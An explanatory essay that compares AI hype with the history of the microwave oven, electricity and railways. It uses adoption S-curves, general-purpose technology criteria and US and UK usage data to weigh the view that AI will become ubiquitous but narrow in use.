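# Technology hype and AI: what the microwave oven, electricity and the railways suggest about AI expectations

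## Hype, adoption and general-purpose technologies: the basic ideas

Hype means public or investor expectations that run ahead of what a technology can do or earn at the time. Since late 2022 people have often used the word about artificial intelligence (AI), usually with a comparison. In EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), a short review of past investment booms, enthusiasts compare AI to the railway, electric power, the car, the personal computer and the internet, while sceptics compare it to a bubble, a rapid rise in asset prices followed by a large fall.

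The claim that AI is "hyped like the railways" can mean several things. The American railways of the nineteenth century became a foundation of the economy, but many of the companies that built them went bankrupt. The claim could therefore be a forecast that AI will have lasting uses, a warning to its investors, or a complaint about press coverage.

### Four things in one word

Discussions of hype usually mix up four things. The first is the promise, which is what makers, investors and journalists said the technology would do. The second is adoption, the share of people or firms that own the technology or have used it at all. The third is depth of use, which is how often adopters use it and for how much of the relevant work. The fourth is the returns, meaning who earned money from it and how much.

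An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a company launches a machine that folds laundry and advertises that it will end folding by hand. Twenty-five years later, 90% of homes own one, but it works on little besides towels, so owners use it for only 5% of their laundry. If every home has about the same amount of laundry, the machines do 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of the nation's folding. A dozen rivals have copied the design, and the price has fallen almost to cost. The company's shareholders have lost most of their money, while households have a cheap machine they like.

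The folding machine fell far short of its advertisements, but judged by the number of machines, it would count as one of the most successful appliances ever sold. Two people could disagree about whether it was overhyped and both have their facts right, because one is judging it by ownership and the other by the folding it did.

Returns need to be interpreted carefully because the people who gain from a technology are often not the people who paid to build it. EconoFact distinguishes two ways a boom can end, though both look much the same on a stock chart. In a "dashed expectations" ending, the technology does little for productivity (output per hour worked) or profits, at least for some years. In a "profitability bust", the gains are real, but investors cannot capture enough of them to justify what they spent. The wider economy may keep benefiting even as the companies that built the technology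 shrink.

### The adoption curve

Adoption tends to follow a pattern. If one plots the share of potential users who have taken up a new product against time, the line often looks like a stretched letter S: nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as it nears a ceiling. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of how economists measure the spread of technologies, give the usual formula, the logistic curve:

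$$L_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $L_t$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, and $\delta_1$ is the ceiling on that share. The parameter $\delta_3$ sets the speed of adoption, and $\delta_2$ shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling.

Economists have several explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. One treats adoption like an epidemic. People learn about a product from those who already have it, so news spreads slowly while owners are few, quickly when many owners mix with many non-owners, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell. Another explanation is that buyers differ. A few would gain so much that they buy at almost any price, a few will never find the product worthwhile, and most fall in between and buy within a fairly short period as it becomes cheaper or better. A third explanation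 is imitation. Early buyers experiment with rival versions, and once one version pulls ahead, the remaining buyers copy them.

Early growth gives a fair idea of an adoption curve's speed but almost none of its ceiling, which is much easier to see afterwards. The folding machine has a ceiling of 90% of homes, a speed of 0.3 a year and its halfway point in year 15. A second product might have the same speed, a ceiling of only 30% and a halfway point a little after year 11. In year 5 the first is in 4.3% of homes and the second in 3.9%, a gap that a household survey could easily miss. By year 15 they are in 45% and 22.5% of homes, and by year 25 in 86% and just under 30%. This is one reason why forecasts made in the first years of a technology can be far too high or far too low.

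Comin and Mestieri cite work by Cox and Alm on the United States, which found that the time a new product took to reach a quarter of its potential adopters fell over the twentieth century. Most of the products were household durables. A new technology that spreads faster than all earlier ones is partly continuing that trend, so its speed alone is weak evidence that it matters more than they did.

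### Why counting adopters is not enough

The standard count treats a firm as an adopter whether one employee uses a technology or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri propose measuring use directly. For payment cards, they would count card transactions per person instead of the share of people who hold a card. Transactions per person equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder.

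Adoption often doesn't follow an S-curve when the measure includes how intensively people use a technology. Comin and Mestieri describe a test on 115 technologies across many countries, most of them measured by intensity of use. The S-curve fitted badly in 53% of the 3,921 technology-and-country pairs where it could reasonably apply. In the largest group of failures, which included personal computers and cash machines, the curve's ceiling kept rising. Use can keep deepening after ownership levels off, so a flat adoption line does not mean that a technology has had its full effect.

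The depth of adoption has also mattered for which countries became rich. Comin and Mestieri report a finding by Clark that, around 1910, how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the differences in mill productivity between countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2022) found that differences in when technologies arrived account for a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them account for the widening in the twentieth. These results concern whole countries and do not automatically apply to households or single firms, but they are a good reason to distrust any argument that a technology has changed the economy just because nearly everyone has it.

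### What makes a technology general-purpose

Some technologies matter far more than others with equally wide adoption, and economists have a name for them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*, gave the idea its standard form. A general-purpose technology meets three criteria:

1. It comes into wide use across most of the economy.
2. It keeps improving, and so becomes cheaper or better for its users over time.
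3. It prompts further invention in the industries that use it.

The third criterion, that a technology leads to other inventions, matters most for long-run growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains it by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns motion into electric current. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread almost everywhere and made workplaces safer and more productive. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its old rate. If an invention like the bulb adds 2% to output per hour over twenty years, growth is about 0.1 percentage points faster each year, but only for those twenty years. The dynamo was different because it led to other inventions, including new factory layouts and industrial processes. Each gave growth its own temporary boost, and the boosts overlapped.

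The criteria are open to argument. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies meet each of them to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. Even the light bulb is a doubtful case, because demand for lighting helped bring about the central power station. Baily and colleagues adapt a list of past examples that runs from the domestication of plants through writing, printing, the steam engine, the railway and electricity to the computer and the internet, and does not include the microwave oven.

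Most economists who have applied the criteria to AI conclude that it qualifies or probably will. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats all three as already satisfied. The OECD is more careful in its working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, where it finds that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify". In 2025, Baily and colleagues found "substantial evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, but the peer-reviewed version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), calls the evidence "suggestive". Some caution is unavoidable because nobody can fully observe the inventions a technology leads to until years later.

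Even a firm yes would settle less than it seems to. The label is a claim about how wide and how lasting a technology's effects are. It gives no date for them, and it does not identify who will make money. The railway is on the list, and many of its investors were ruined. (Economists often shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT. The GPT in ChatGPT is unrelated and stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

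### Generative AI, AI agents and the start of the boom

Generative AI is the branch of AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Chatbots have existed since the 1960s, when ELIZA played a psychotherapist, but programs of that kind followed rules that people had written. Generative systems use deep learning instead, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. Developers start with a large network of simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. They run enormous quantities of text or images through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. Text models learn to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train the model further on narrower material and on human judgements of its answers, and build it into a product with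 a chat window, web access and filters.

A model trained in this way writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit what came before. The same procedure can produce a business letter, a computer program or a story in the style of Edgar Allan Poe, but it can also produce fluent answers that are false.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. The user states a goal in ordinary language. Software around the model gives it access to things like a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls, and the system then repeatedly plans a step, takes it and checks the result. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next line of code for a programmer to accept or reject. A programmer can now ask an agent to find and fix a fault, and the agent reads the files, changes them and runs the tests. Surveys that record only whether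 someone has "used AI" don't distinguish this programmer from a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe.

Accounts of the present boom generally date it from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022 according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI had finished training the family of models behind ChatGPT early that year, and people with some technical skill could already use its models through short programs or a website for experimenting. ChatGPT made a model available for free in a plain chat window. The boom therefore began with a jump in adoption more than with a jump in what the technology could do.

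OpenAI (2022) made modest claims for ChatGPT at launch, introducing it as a research preview and warning that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Any comparison of AI with its makers' promises has to specify which makers made them and when.

### Five views of AI

Five views of where AI is heading draw on different parts of this history. The first compares AI to the microwave oven, which was supposed to replace the stove but became mainly a device for reheating. On this view, nearly everyone will have AI and use it for a narrow set of convenient jobs. The second is that expectations move in a predictable cycle, which the consultancy Gartner draws as a curve, so disappointment with AI is a stage on the way to routine use. The third is that AI will be as slow as electricity, because its large effects must wait for complementary investment, the spending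 on skills, equipment and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. The fourth compares AI to the railways, a boom that cost investors a great deal of money but left behind something useful. The fifth is that most forecasts have underestimated AI.

Some of these views are compatible. Someone can consistently believe that AI will change work as slowly as electricity did and that many of the companies now paying for data centres will never earn their money back, because the first belief is about depth of use and the second is about financial returns. The microwave and electricity views conflict. Under either view, AI may be in almost every home and office while doing only a small part of the work there, but the two views differ on whether that part will grow.

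## The microwave oven: what was promised, what happened and why

The microwave view of AI relies on an account that is roughly right about cooking but less accurate about sales. For twenty years almost nobody bought a microwave oven for the home, and then American households adopted it faster than the industry's forecasters expected.

### From radar to the kitchen counter

Engineers were cooking with radio waves before the Second World War. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1933, the electrical company Westinghouse cooked steaks and potatoes between two metal plates with a 10-kilowatt radio transmitter. Bell Labs, General Electric and RCA worked on similar ideas, according to Charles Spence's *Reconsidering the microwave* (2025), a review of the oven's history and reputation. None of these ideas led to a product.

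Raytheon, an American maker of radar equipment, had a stronger motive. Early in 1945 its president, Laurence Marshall, expected the war to end within a year or two. Losing its military contracts would then cost Raytheon at least half its revenue, according to Invention & Technology's *The Greatest Discovery Since Fire*, so Marshall needed something to sell to civilians. The idea of microwave heating clearly had more than one source, though popular accounts credit the Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer with discovering it by accident. Spencer did file the patent. Spence dates the filing to 1946, but Marsh (2022), in *Always Break Yolks*, places it two years before the first oven went on sale in 1947, or 1945.

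The 1947 oven, the Radarange, was built for commercial kitchens. It stood five and a half feet tall, weighed more than 750 pounds, needed water cooling and cost about $5,000. The stove company Tappan brought out the first home model in 1955. It was about the size of an ordinary range and cost $1,300, which *The Other Kitchen Debate* (Gamber, 2022), a history of the oven and its safety scares, puts at more than $11,000 in 2020 money. About ten years later, Time magazine judged that the home ovens had flopped because they cost too much to buy and repair and sometimes turned meat "a bilious grey".

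Raytheon bought the appliance maker Amana in the mid-1960s, and in 1967 it began selling a countertop oven under the Amana name for $495. This was a tenth of the 1947 price, but still over $3,600 in 2017 dollars (The Saturday Evening Post, 2017). American manufacturers sold 40,000 household ovens in 1970. *Microwave Ovens*, an encyclopedia entry, puts annual sales at 1 million by 1975 and 10 million by 1985. In 1975 microwave ovens outsold gas ranges for the first time.

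Sales took off in the middle of a scare about radiation. In 1969 government scientists tested a random sample of microwave ovens and found that about a third leaked more than a proposed federal limit. The limit, which took effect in 1971 and still applies, is 5 milliwatts per square centimetre at any point in an oven's life, measured about two inches from its surface. In March 1973 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, warned that it could not call any of the 15 ovens it had tested "completely safe". The next month its magazine, Consumer Reports, labelled microwave ovens "not recommended", on the grounds that nobody had established a safe level of exposure. By 1976 the New York Times was describing sales as "sizzling" again.

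### What people promised

The earliest promise was about canteens. Marshall had struggled to get hot lunches to Raytheon's wartime factory workers. The company's 1974 history, which Tedium (2023) quotes, describes him imagining central kitchens and "a complete revolution" in supplying hot food to large numbers of people.

Journalists soon promised a revolution in home cooking too. HiLobrow's *Stuffed (10)* (2016) quotes a 1947 article about a demonstration meal, with corn on the cob and apple pie, that cooked in 3 minutes 45 seconds. The writer promised that wives could now stay at the bridge table until the last minute. In 1949 the chief chef of the ocean liner America vowed to cook everything in his giant microwave oven.

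Advertisers made similar claims for the countertop model. Amana's 1968 advertisement showed the oven surrounded by a turkey, a lobster, a pork loin and a whole eggplant, with the words "No more slaving over a hot stove". That April a magazine tester wrote that his wife was cooking "elaborate dinners" in less time than it took to read the instructions on a frozen one. Popular Science's *April 1968* (2012) reprints his examples, which included a rare sirloin steak in five minutes. A year later Amana was calling the oven the greatest cooking discovery since fire.

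A Florida newspaper article of January 1977, reprinted in Click Americana's *1970s microwave ovens*, reports that one manufacturer claimed its oven could do 80% of a family's cooking. A home economist who gave demonstrations for a local dealer put the figure as high as 95% for people who ate little deep-fried food. She also warned her audiences against using the oven only as a "bun warmer". The article also listed foods that the oven could not cook well, including toast, doughnuts, angel food cake and popcorn, so readers in 1977 could already learn about many of its limits.

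Marie T. Smith made a bolder prediction about the microwave than any advertiser. She was an American housewife with no professional training who had lived without a stove since the early 1970s. She spent about ten years cooking every kind of food in a microwave and published the results in 1985 as *Microwave Cooking for One*. In its introduction she predicted that the microwave would replace the stove as the stove had replaced the campfire. The blogger Malmesbury, in *My journey to the microwave alternate timeline*, points out that this was reasonable to believe in 1985, because sales were climbing steeply, women were taking paid jobs in large numbers, and more people were cooking only for themselves.

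The boldest forecasts came from the Campbell Microwave Institute, a research unit of the Campbell Soup Company. It told the Los Angeles Times (*New Waves*, 1988) that Americans would do half of their cooking by microwave in 1990, and that around 2001 eight in ten homes and a quarter of cars would have a microwave oven. Campbell sold frozen dinners and soup, so it had an interest in these forecasts coming true. Manufacturers were sometimes more cautious. In July 1986 they told Stars and Stripes (1986) that, at least in the short term, most people would rather reheat and defrost than cook a full meal.

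### How many homes had one

Spence's review gives two incompatible figures for the share of American homes with a microwave oven in 1976. One passage puts it at 4%. A few lines later, the review says microwave ovens overtook dishwashers that year and reached nearly 60% of homes, or about 52 million households. The official statistics below resolve the conflict. The shares up to 2005 come from *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*, a table drawn from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) household energy survey. The last row comes from the latest round of that survey, in EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026).

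| Year | Homes with a microwave oven | Homes with a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 8% | 35% |
| 1980 | 14% | 37% |
| 1984 | 34% | 38% |
| 1987 | 61% | 43% |
| 1990 | 79% | 45% |
| 1993 | 84% | 45% |
| 1997 | 83% | 50% |
| 2005 | 88% | 58% |
| 2024 | 95% | 75% |

The passage probably describes 1987 under the wrong date. Ownership can't have been 60% in 1976 if it was 8% two years later, and 52 million homes would have been two-thirds of the country's 77 million households in 1978. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microwaves, more microwaves, and more microwaves*, from around 1988, reported a market research firm's finding that microwave ownership had reached almost 60% the year before, passing that of dishwashers. The lower figure for 1976 is about right, since the Florida newspaper put the number of homes with a microwave at 2.5 million in January 1977, a little over 3%.

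The table traces the S-curve that economists expect. Ownership rose by three percentage points a year between 1978 and 1980, by nine a year between 1984 and 1987, when it passed half of its eventual ceiling, and by hardly anything after 1993. (The survey first asked whether a home had a microwave and later whether the household used one, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable.)

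### How much cooking it did

The Campbell forecasters underestimated how quickly Americans would buy microwaves and overestimated how much they would cook in them. They expected 80% of homes to own one around the turn of the century, but the survey found that 79% already did in 1990. They also expected Americans to do half of their cooking in it by 1990, but the actual share was closer to a fifth.

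That estimate comes from the market researchers NPD Group. According to NPD figures in Progressive Grocer's *Americans ‘Nuking’ More than Cooking*, Americans microwaved about 20% of the meals they ate at home in both 1990 and 2007. *Microwave cooking faces dim future*, a trade article from the mid-1990s, reports that 19% of home meals in 1992 were cooked in the microwave and 42% on the stove. By then the Campbell institute was forecasting 27% for 1995, but that forecast was wrong too.

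Dividing the share of home meals that were microwaved by the share of homes with a microwave gives a rough measure of how much owners used the oven. If owners and non-owners ate at home equally often, owners microwaved about 25% of their home meals in 1990 (0.20 ÷ 0.79). By 2007, when around nine homes in ten had a microwave, the figure was about 22%. Later buyers didn't raise the average, nor did early buyers learn to do much more with the oven over time.

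Owners mostly used their microwaves to warm food. In the survey behind the trade article, 93% heated leftovers, 79% warmed other food and 75% defrosted. Coffee was the most commonly microwaved item in the late 1980s, ahead of vegetables, casseroles and potatoes. Nearly all owners (95%) were "very or extremely satisfied". A household that bought a microwave because of the 1968 advertisement would have had reason to complain, but few people seem to have judged their ovens by the advertisements.

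On 31 May 1995, the New York Times published an article headlined "The Revolution that Never Happened". A week later, the engineer John Lienhard discussed it in the University of Houston radio essay *Microwave Oven*. He reported that food companies had offered almost a thousand special microwave foods in 1988, and that fewer than half survived. The Betty Crocker microwave cookbook was a best-seller in 1981, but its 1991 revision did poorly. Lienhard considered the microwave a secondary kitchen appliance, like the toaster and the electric can opener.

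Whether the microwave is "second-class" depends on whether we count uses or minutes. Among American homes that used a microwave in 2024, 51% ran it eight or more times a week. Only 29% of homes with a range used its burners that often, and 4% used its oven that often. By number of uses, the microwave is the most important cooking appliance. But heating a cup of coffee counts as one use, the same as simmering a stew all afternoon. Williams, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Surveys of Microwave Ovens in U.S. Homes*, asked 2,258 owners online how often and for how long they ran their microwaves, and weighted the answers to match the population. The average was about 1,030 uses a year at 2.6 minutes each, or just over seven minutes a day.

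British figures are lower still. *Microwaves creating a buzz again as more Britons try to save* (Butler, 2023) reported an estimate by the research firm Kantar that people in the UK cooked almost one main meal a week primarily by microwave. At one main meal a day, that is less than one in seven, even after an 8% rise in a year when many households were trying to cut their energy bills. Mintel's *Cooking makes a comeback and this time, we're doing it in style* (2008) found that only 11% of Britons regularly microwaved an evening meal. The American figures cover all meals at home and the British ones mostly dinners, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

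### Why it heats well and browns badly

A microwave oven's magnetron, a type of vacuum tube, sends radio waves into a metal box. The waves' electric field reverses direction billions of times a second. A water molecule has a slight positive charge on one side and a slight negative charge on the other, so the reversing field keeps turning it. The turning molecules jostle their neighbours, which heats the food. Ice cubes melt slowly in a microwave because their molecules sit in a rigid lattice and can hardly turn.

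The time needed to heat a portion of food follows from its mass and the power it absorbs:

$$t = \frac{m c \, \Delta T}{P}$$

Here $m$ is the mass in kilograms, $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature, and $P$ is the power in watts that the food actually absorbs. The constant $c$ is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water. Heating a quarter of a kilogram of water, roughly a mugful, from 20°C to 100°C takes 0.25 × 4,186 × 80, or about 83,700 joules. If the water absorbs 800 watts, this takes about 105 seconds. Because no pan or oven has to warm up first, few other methods heat a single bowl of soup as quickly.

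At 100°C the water boils and stops getting hotter, because the energy now turns it into steam. This takes far more energy than the heating did, about 2.26 million joules per kilogram. At 800 watts the mug would need nearly twelve more minutes to boil dry. Wet food also stays close to 100°C for as long as it holds plenty of water.

Food browns at about 150°C, when its amino acids and sugars combine into dark, tasty compounds in the Maillard reaction. A frying pan at around 200°C quickly dries a thin layer on the surface of a steak, and that layer then heats well past 100°C while the inside stays moist. In a microwave the air around the food stays cool, and the heat inside the food drives moisture out to the surface, which stays damp. By the time the surface is dry enough to brown, most of the steak is dry too, and the result is what Lienhard called "shoe leather". In 1988 Bill Piscek, Campbell's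 manager of marketing research, called the microwave "more of a steamer, not a fryer".

Microwave heating is also uneven. The waves bounce off the metal walls and overlap, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others, so the oven has hot and cold spots a few centimetres apart. A turntable helps by moving the food through them. The waves also weaken as they pass through food, so the centre of a thick piece warms mainly by slow conduction from the outer few centimetres. Frozen food is harder to heat evenly because liquid water absorbs microwaves much better than ice does. Once one patch thaws, it absorbs more of the energy and can be scalding while the next patch is still solid.

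These cold spots matter little in a reheated stew, which is already cooked, but in raw chicken they can leave salmonella alive. After a food poisoning outbreak in 2008, the food safety scientist Doug Powell said that, given how people used microwaves, they were "great for reheating, but maybe not so good for cooking".

The formula also explains why a microwave works best with one portion. Four mugs hold a kilogram of water, so at the same 800 watts they need four times as long as one, about seven minutes. A conventional oven heats four dishes in roughly the time it takes for one. With real food, though, the microwave's cooking time increases less than the formula predicts. In the 1977 newspaper article, one potato took five minutes and four took eight or nine, rather than twenty. The formula treats $P$ as fixed, but a single potato absorbs only part of the oven's output and four absorb more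 of it. Even at nine minutes, the microwave was much faster than a conventional oven, which took an hour according to the article.

So time alone doesn't explain why families kept cooking on the stove. The larger problem in cooking for several people is that potatoes come in different sizes, and each needs its own timing and place in the oven. Malmesbury found it easy to cook one potato but difficult to cook several, and this difficulty is the reason Smith called her book *Microwave Cooking for One*.

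### Testing the other explanations

Several writers doubt that physics is the full explanation, and the blogger Malmesbury tested this at home. Malmesbury bought a browning skillet from the 1980s, a heat-resistant glass-ceramic dish with a tin oxide coating underneath that absorbs microwaves and gets very hot. Following Smith's instructions, Malmesbury heated the skillet empty and then put the food on it.

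Malmesbury cooked half a steak in the microwave and the other half the usual way. The microwaved half was "very promising" and took only a little more practice. Fried eggs came out better than from a pan. The poached egg exploded after about 65 of the 70 seconds at full power that Smith's recipe called for. Malmesbury concluded that most of Smith's claims were believable.

This was one enthusiast's test, and it was not blind, since Malmesbury cooked both halves of the steak and knew which was which. But browning is easy to see without a controlled trial. The test shows that a microwave oven can brown food by heating a pan, which then browns the steak by contact, as it would on a stove. The cook has to own the special skillet, preheat it, weigh the ingredients and follow the timings closely. For a household that already has a stove and a frying pan, this removes most of the reason to use the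 microwave.

Malmesbury's own explanation is cultural. People distrusted an invisible radiation that they associated with radar and the atomic bomb, cooking behind a closed door was no fun, and the oven became embarrassing to own. Malmesbury compares this to Velcro, which went out of fashion once people linked it with toddlers and the elderly.

Fear can explain why some people didn't buy a microwave oven. Osepchuk (1984), in *History of Microwave Heating Applications*, wrote that safety controversies had "perhaps slowed" the industry's growth. He was a Raytheon scientist who had defended the ovens before the Senate in 1973, so he had no reason to exaggerate the effect. But sales still grew 25-fold between 1970 and 1975, despite the Consumers Union warning. Fear also doesn't explain well how owners behaved. Somebody who is afraid of leaking radiation has no reason to heat coffee in the oven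 every morning but refuse to cook a roast in it. By the late 1980s most homes had a microwave oven and people still cooked on the stove, yet Gamber finds that American media by then saw little difference between the dangers of microwave ovens and those of ordinary ones.

Some people were embarrassed to use a microwave. Spence describes online advice for restaurant cooks on how to silence the oven's beep so that diners won't hear it, and quotes the chef Gordon Ramsay saying that "microwaves are for lazy cooks". In the trade article's survey, 13% of owners felt guilty about using theirs. However, the oven's low status may be as much a result of its narrow use as a cause of it, since an appliance that mainly warms up frozen dinners will probably acquire their reputation. According to Spence, professional kitchens all have microwaves, hide them from customers, and use them largely for warming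 and defrosting, much as households do. Some chefs, such as David Chang and Marco Pierre White, praise the oven in public without embarrassment, but the jobs for which people recommend it are still mostly moist ones, like steaming vegetables, cooking fish and warming a terrine.

The explanation most directly relevant to other technologies is that people lacked the skills and cookware, because it implies that they could have had the revolution if they had invested in it. Microwave cooking did need new habits, such as piercing potatoes, breaking egg yolks and buying microwave-safe dishes (The Henry Ford museum, *Americans Adjust to Microwave Cooking*). But manufacturers supplied manuals and recipes, publishers brought out dozens of cookbooks, and for a time every new owner could have a free cooking demonstration at home, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Shops sold browning skillets.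 By 1988 sales of special microwave cookware were falling, because most people were content with the Pyrex they already had. People could have learned the skills and bought the cookware, but they mostly decided that it wasn't worth it.

Two other kitchen inventions help to separate these explanations. The first is sous vide, which means sealing food in a bag and cooking it in a water bath at an exact, fairly low temperature, sometimes for up to 72 hours. Like the microwave, it leaves food unbrowned, but it has high status thanks to restaurant chefs such as Heston Blumenthal and Thomas Keller. Home machines appeared around 2009 at about $400, plus about $100 for the vacuum sealer. Few households took up sous vide despite that status, and Spence's review links this to the cost and the expertise required.

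The air fryer, a small oven that blows very hot air around the food, has had much better luck. It browns, it is quick, and it needs no special dishes and hardly any instruction. In 2024, 44% of American homes used one at least once a week. Households were clearly willing to let a new machine take over some of their cooking when it did the browning for them. (Weekly use doesn't measure how much of the cooking it does, and many air fryers may spend their lives on frozen chips.)

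The best explanation is therefore the physical one, combined with the fact that nearly every home already had a stove. Even if the microwave had cooked steak well, people would have gone on frying it as long as the pan was more convenient. Unlike fear or snobbery, the physics predicts quite well which foods people would microwave, though fear probably delayed some purchases and snobbery may have put some cooks off experimenting.

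### What the oven did change

Packaged food changed the most. By 1986 Campbell had replaced the aluminium trays of its Swanson frozen dinners with plastic, and it planned to change its frozen food recipes within two years so that the food would taste the same from a microwave or a conventional oven. Manufacturers also found a way to brown food without extra work for the cook. Pillsbury added a thin layer of aluminium to its pizza packaging that absorbed microwaves and, like a browning skillet, got hot enough to brown the crust.

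Food companies launched 284 microwave products in 1987 and 959 in 1990, when such products made up nearly a tenth of all new foods. By 1993 the share was under 3%, and sales of microwave foods were far below the $4 billion a year the industry had hoped to reach by 1995. The fall in launches reflected manufacturers' disappointment more than a change in how people cooked, since households microwaved about a fifth of their meals throughout.

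Popcorn did best of all. In January 1977 the Florida newspaper listed it among the foods that didn't work, but it is almost perfectly suited to the microwave. Each kernel is a sealed container, so the water inside can heat well past 100°C under pressure until the hull bursts. (The same pressure makes an egg explode in its shell.) After manufacturers designed a suitable bag, retail sales of microwave popcorn reached $350 million in 1987, 44% of all the unpopped popcorn that Americans bought.

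People did eventually use the microwave for more of their meals. NPD's figure rose from about 20% of home meals in 2007 to about 30% in 2008, some eighteen years after the oven had reached nearly four in five homes. More people were eating at home to save money, and the food marketing expert Phil Lempert also credited new frozen food packages that steamed their contents. Stovetop use fell over a longer period, from 52% of Americans' main meals in 1985 to 33% by about 2009. The microwave can't have caused most of that fall, because its own share didn't change for seventeen of those years.

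## The view that AI will be another microwave

In early August 2025 Colin Cornaby published a satire in which a restaurant owner marvels at how quickly microwave ovens have improved since they came out a few years earlier. The owner reasons that because today's oven can cook a frozen burrito, tomorrow's will cook a whole Thanksgiving dinner, and that in ten years a microwave may be able to run the country. According to the title, cooks who can't accept this should get out of the kitchen. The editor who reprinted the opening in Conffab's *In the Future All Food Will Be Cooked in a Microwave* (2025) likes using AI for software, but thought the joke was fair to at least some of AI's promoters.

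Cornaby chose the microwave for its history. In a reply to mrudokas (2025), a reader on the social network Mastodon, he wrote that there had been a craze for microwaving everything, and that people went back to restaurants and regular cooking once the novelty wore off. The craze did exist in advertisements and food companies' plans, but most households kept using their stoves throughout.

Other writers make the comparison seriously. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stephen Marche wrote in The Atlantic that AI would kill the undergraduate essay. Nearly two years later, in *AI Is a Language Microwave* (2024), he explained why he had become more hopeful, using a comparison borrowed from the poet Jason Guriel. Marche thinks AI is superb at formulaic writing and at working through established problems, and he advises professors who don't want students to use it to stop asking them to "reheat old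 ideas". He likens the writing that matters to a grilled cheese sandwich, which anyone can make in a microwave but most people would rather have buttered and crispy from a pan.

In *Artificial Intelligence is a Microwave*, a software developer argues that salesmen offered the microwave as a companion to the stove, whereas AI's promoters say it will replace the chef. Amana's advertisements made bolder claims for the microwave than that, so the two cases are more alike than the developer thinks.

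These writers share an argument that has four steps:

1. AI does some easy tasks very fast.
2. Its promoters extrapolate from those tasks to a whole craft, such as writing, programming or medicine.
3. The rest of the craft needs something that AI lacks.
4. AI will therefore end up everywhere and replace little.

The view depends mostly on the claim that AI lacks something the craft needs. Hardly anyone disputes that AI does easy tasks fast. Promoters reason badly when they extrapolate from this to harder tasks, but bad reasoning sometimes leads to true conclusions. The restaurant owner's logic would have been just as poor if microwaves had turned out to roast turkeys well.

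### Easy tasks, done fast

A microwave oven does one thing in much the same way every time, while generative AI does many things with uneven reliability. A microwave's owner soon notices that it makes toast limp, but a chatbot's false answer can read as well as a true one, so the user often has to check it.

Checking takes time, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand. Getting an answer from AI takes $a$ minutes and checking it takes $c$ minutes. With probability $p$ the answer is useless and the person has to do the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is then

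$$E = a + c + pT$$

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it in 2 minutes and checking the draft takes 20, but one draft in four is useless and the writer has to write the report by hand after all, which adds an average of 15 minutes. The expected time is then 37 minutes, a saving of 23. If checking takes 45 minutes, the expected time is 62 minutes, which is 2 minutes longer than writing the report without AI.

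AI has far more possible uses than a microwave oven, but because its reliability is uneven, many of them carry a risk of error that reheating food does not.

### From a burrito to Thanksgiving dinner

Some people who extrapolate have good reason to be impressed by AI. *Don't let your tools distort your reality* (2026), by a web designer who once made architectural renderings, blames much of the hype on software developers, who see AI taking over their own work and assume it will do the same to everyone else's. Company leaders go further. According to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proclaimed in August 2026 that we are already in "the Singularity", a hypothetical point after which technology advances too fast for people to foresee the results.

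The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host that podcast, make the broadest case that AI is oversold. They wrote their book, *The AI Con*, in late 2024, when they felt the bubble was at its height. *The AI Con* defines hype as promotion that tells people they must buy or invest early or miss out. This is narrower than defining hype as expectations that run ahead of a technology, because it requires somebody with something to sell.

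Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. Companies apply it to at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things such as photographs, recommending products or posts, transcribing and translating, and generating text and images. When these share a name, a fluent chatbot makes people more willing to trust an unrelated program that decides who receives welfare benefits. The promoters' error is worse than the restaurant owner's, because he was only extrapolating from one microwave to a better one.

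They recommend asking what exactly a system automates, how it was evaluated, and who benefits or suffers. According to Mulvihill's (2026) *CBR* review of the book's last chapter, they treat a product as pure hype if its seller won't provide this information. This is sound advice for a buyer, but it can't settle how far AI will go, because a company may keep quiet about a system that works.

Extrapolation has also sometimes been right. Someone who predicted from the early coding assistants that AI would one day find and fix faults by itself would have sounded like Cornaby's restaurant owner, but programmers now use AI agents that do this. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a reply to an Atlantic essay that called AI a con, advised the essay's writer to download Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

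A defender of the microwave view can answer that popcorn suited the microwave almost perfectly, but this did not mean the microwave would cook roasts well. Code may also suit AI for a special reason, since a programmer can run it to see whether it works. Much other work has no such test. Whether AI's success spreads beyond software is therefore better evidence about the microwave view than its success in software.

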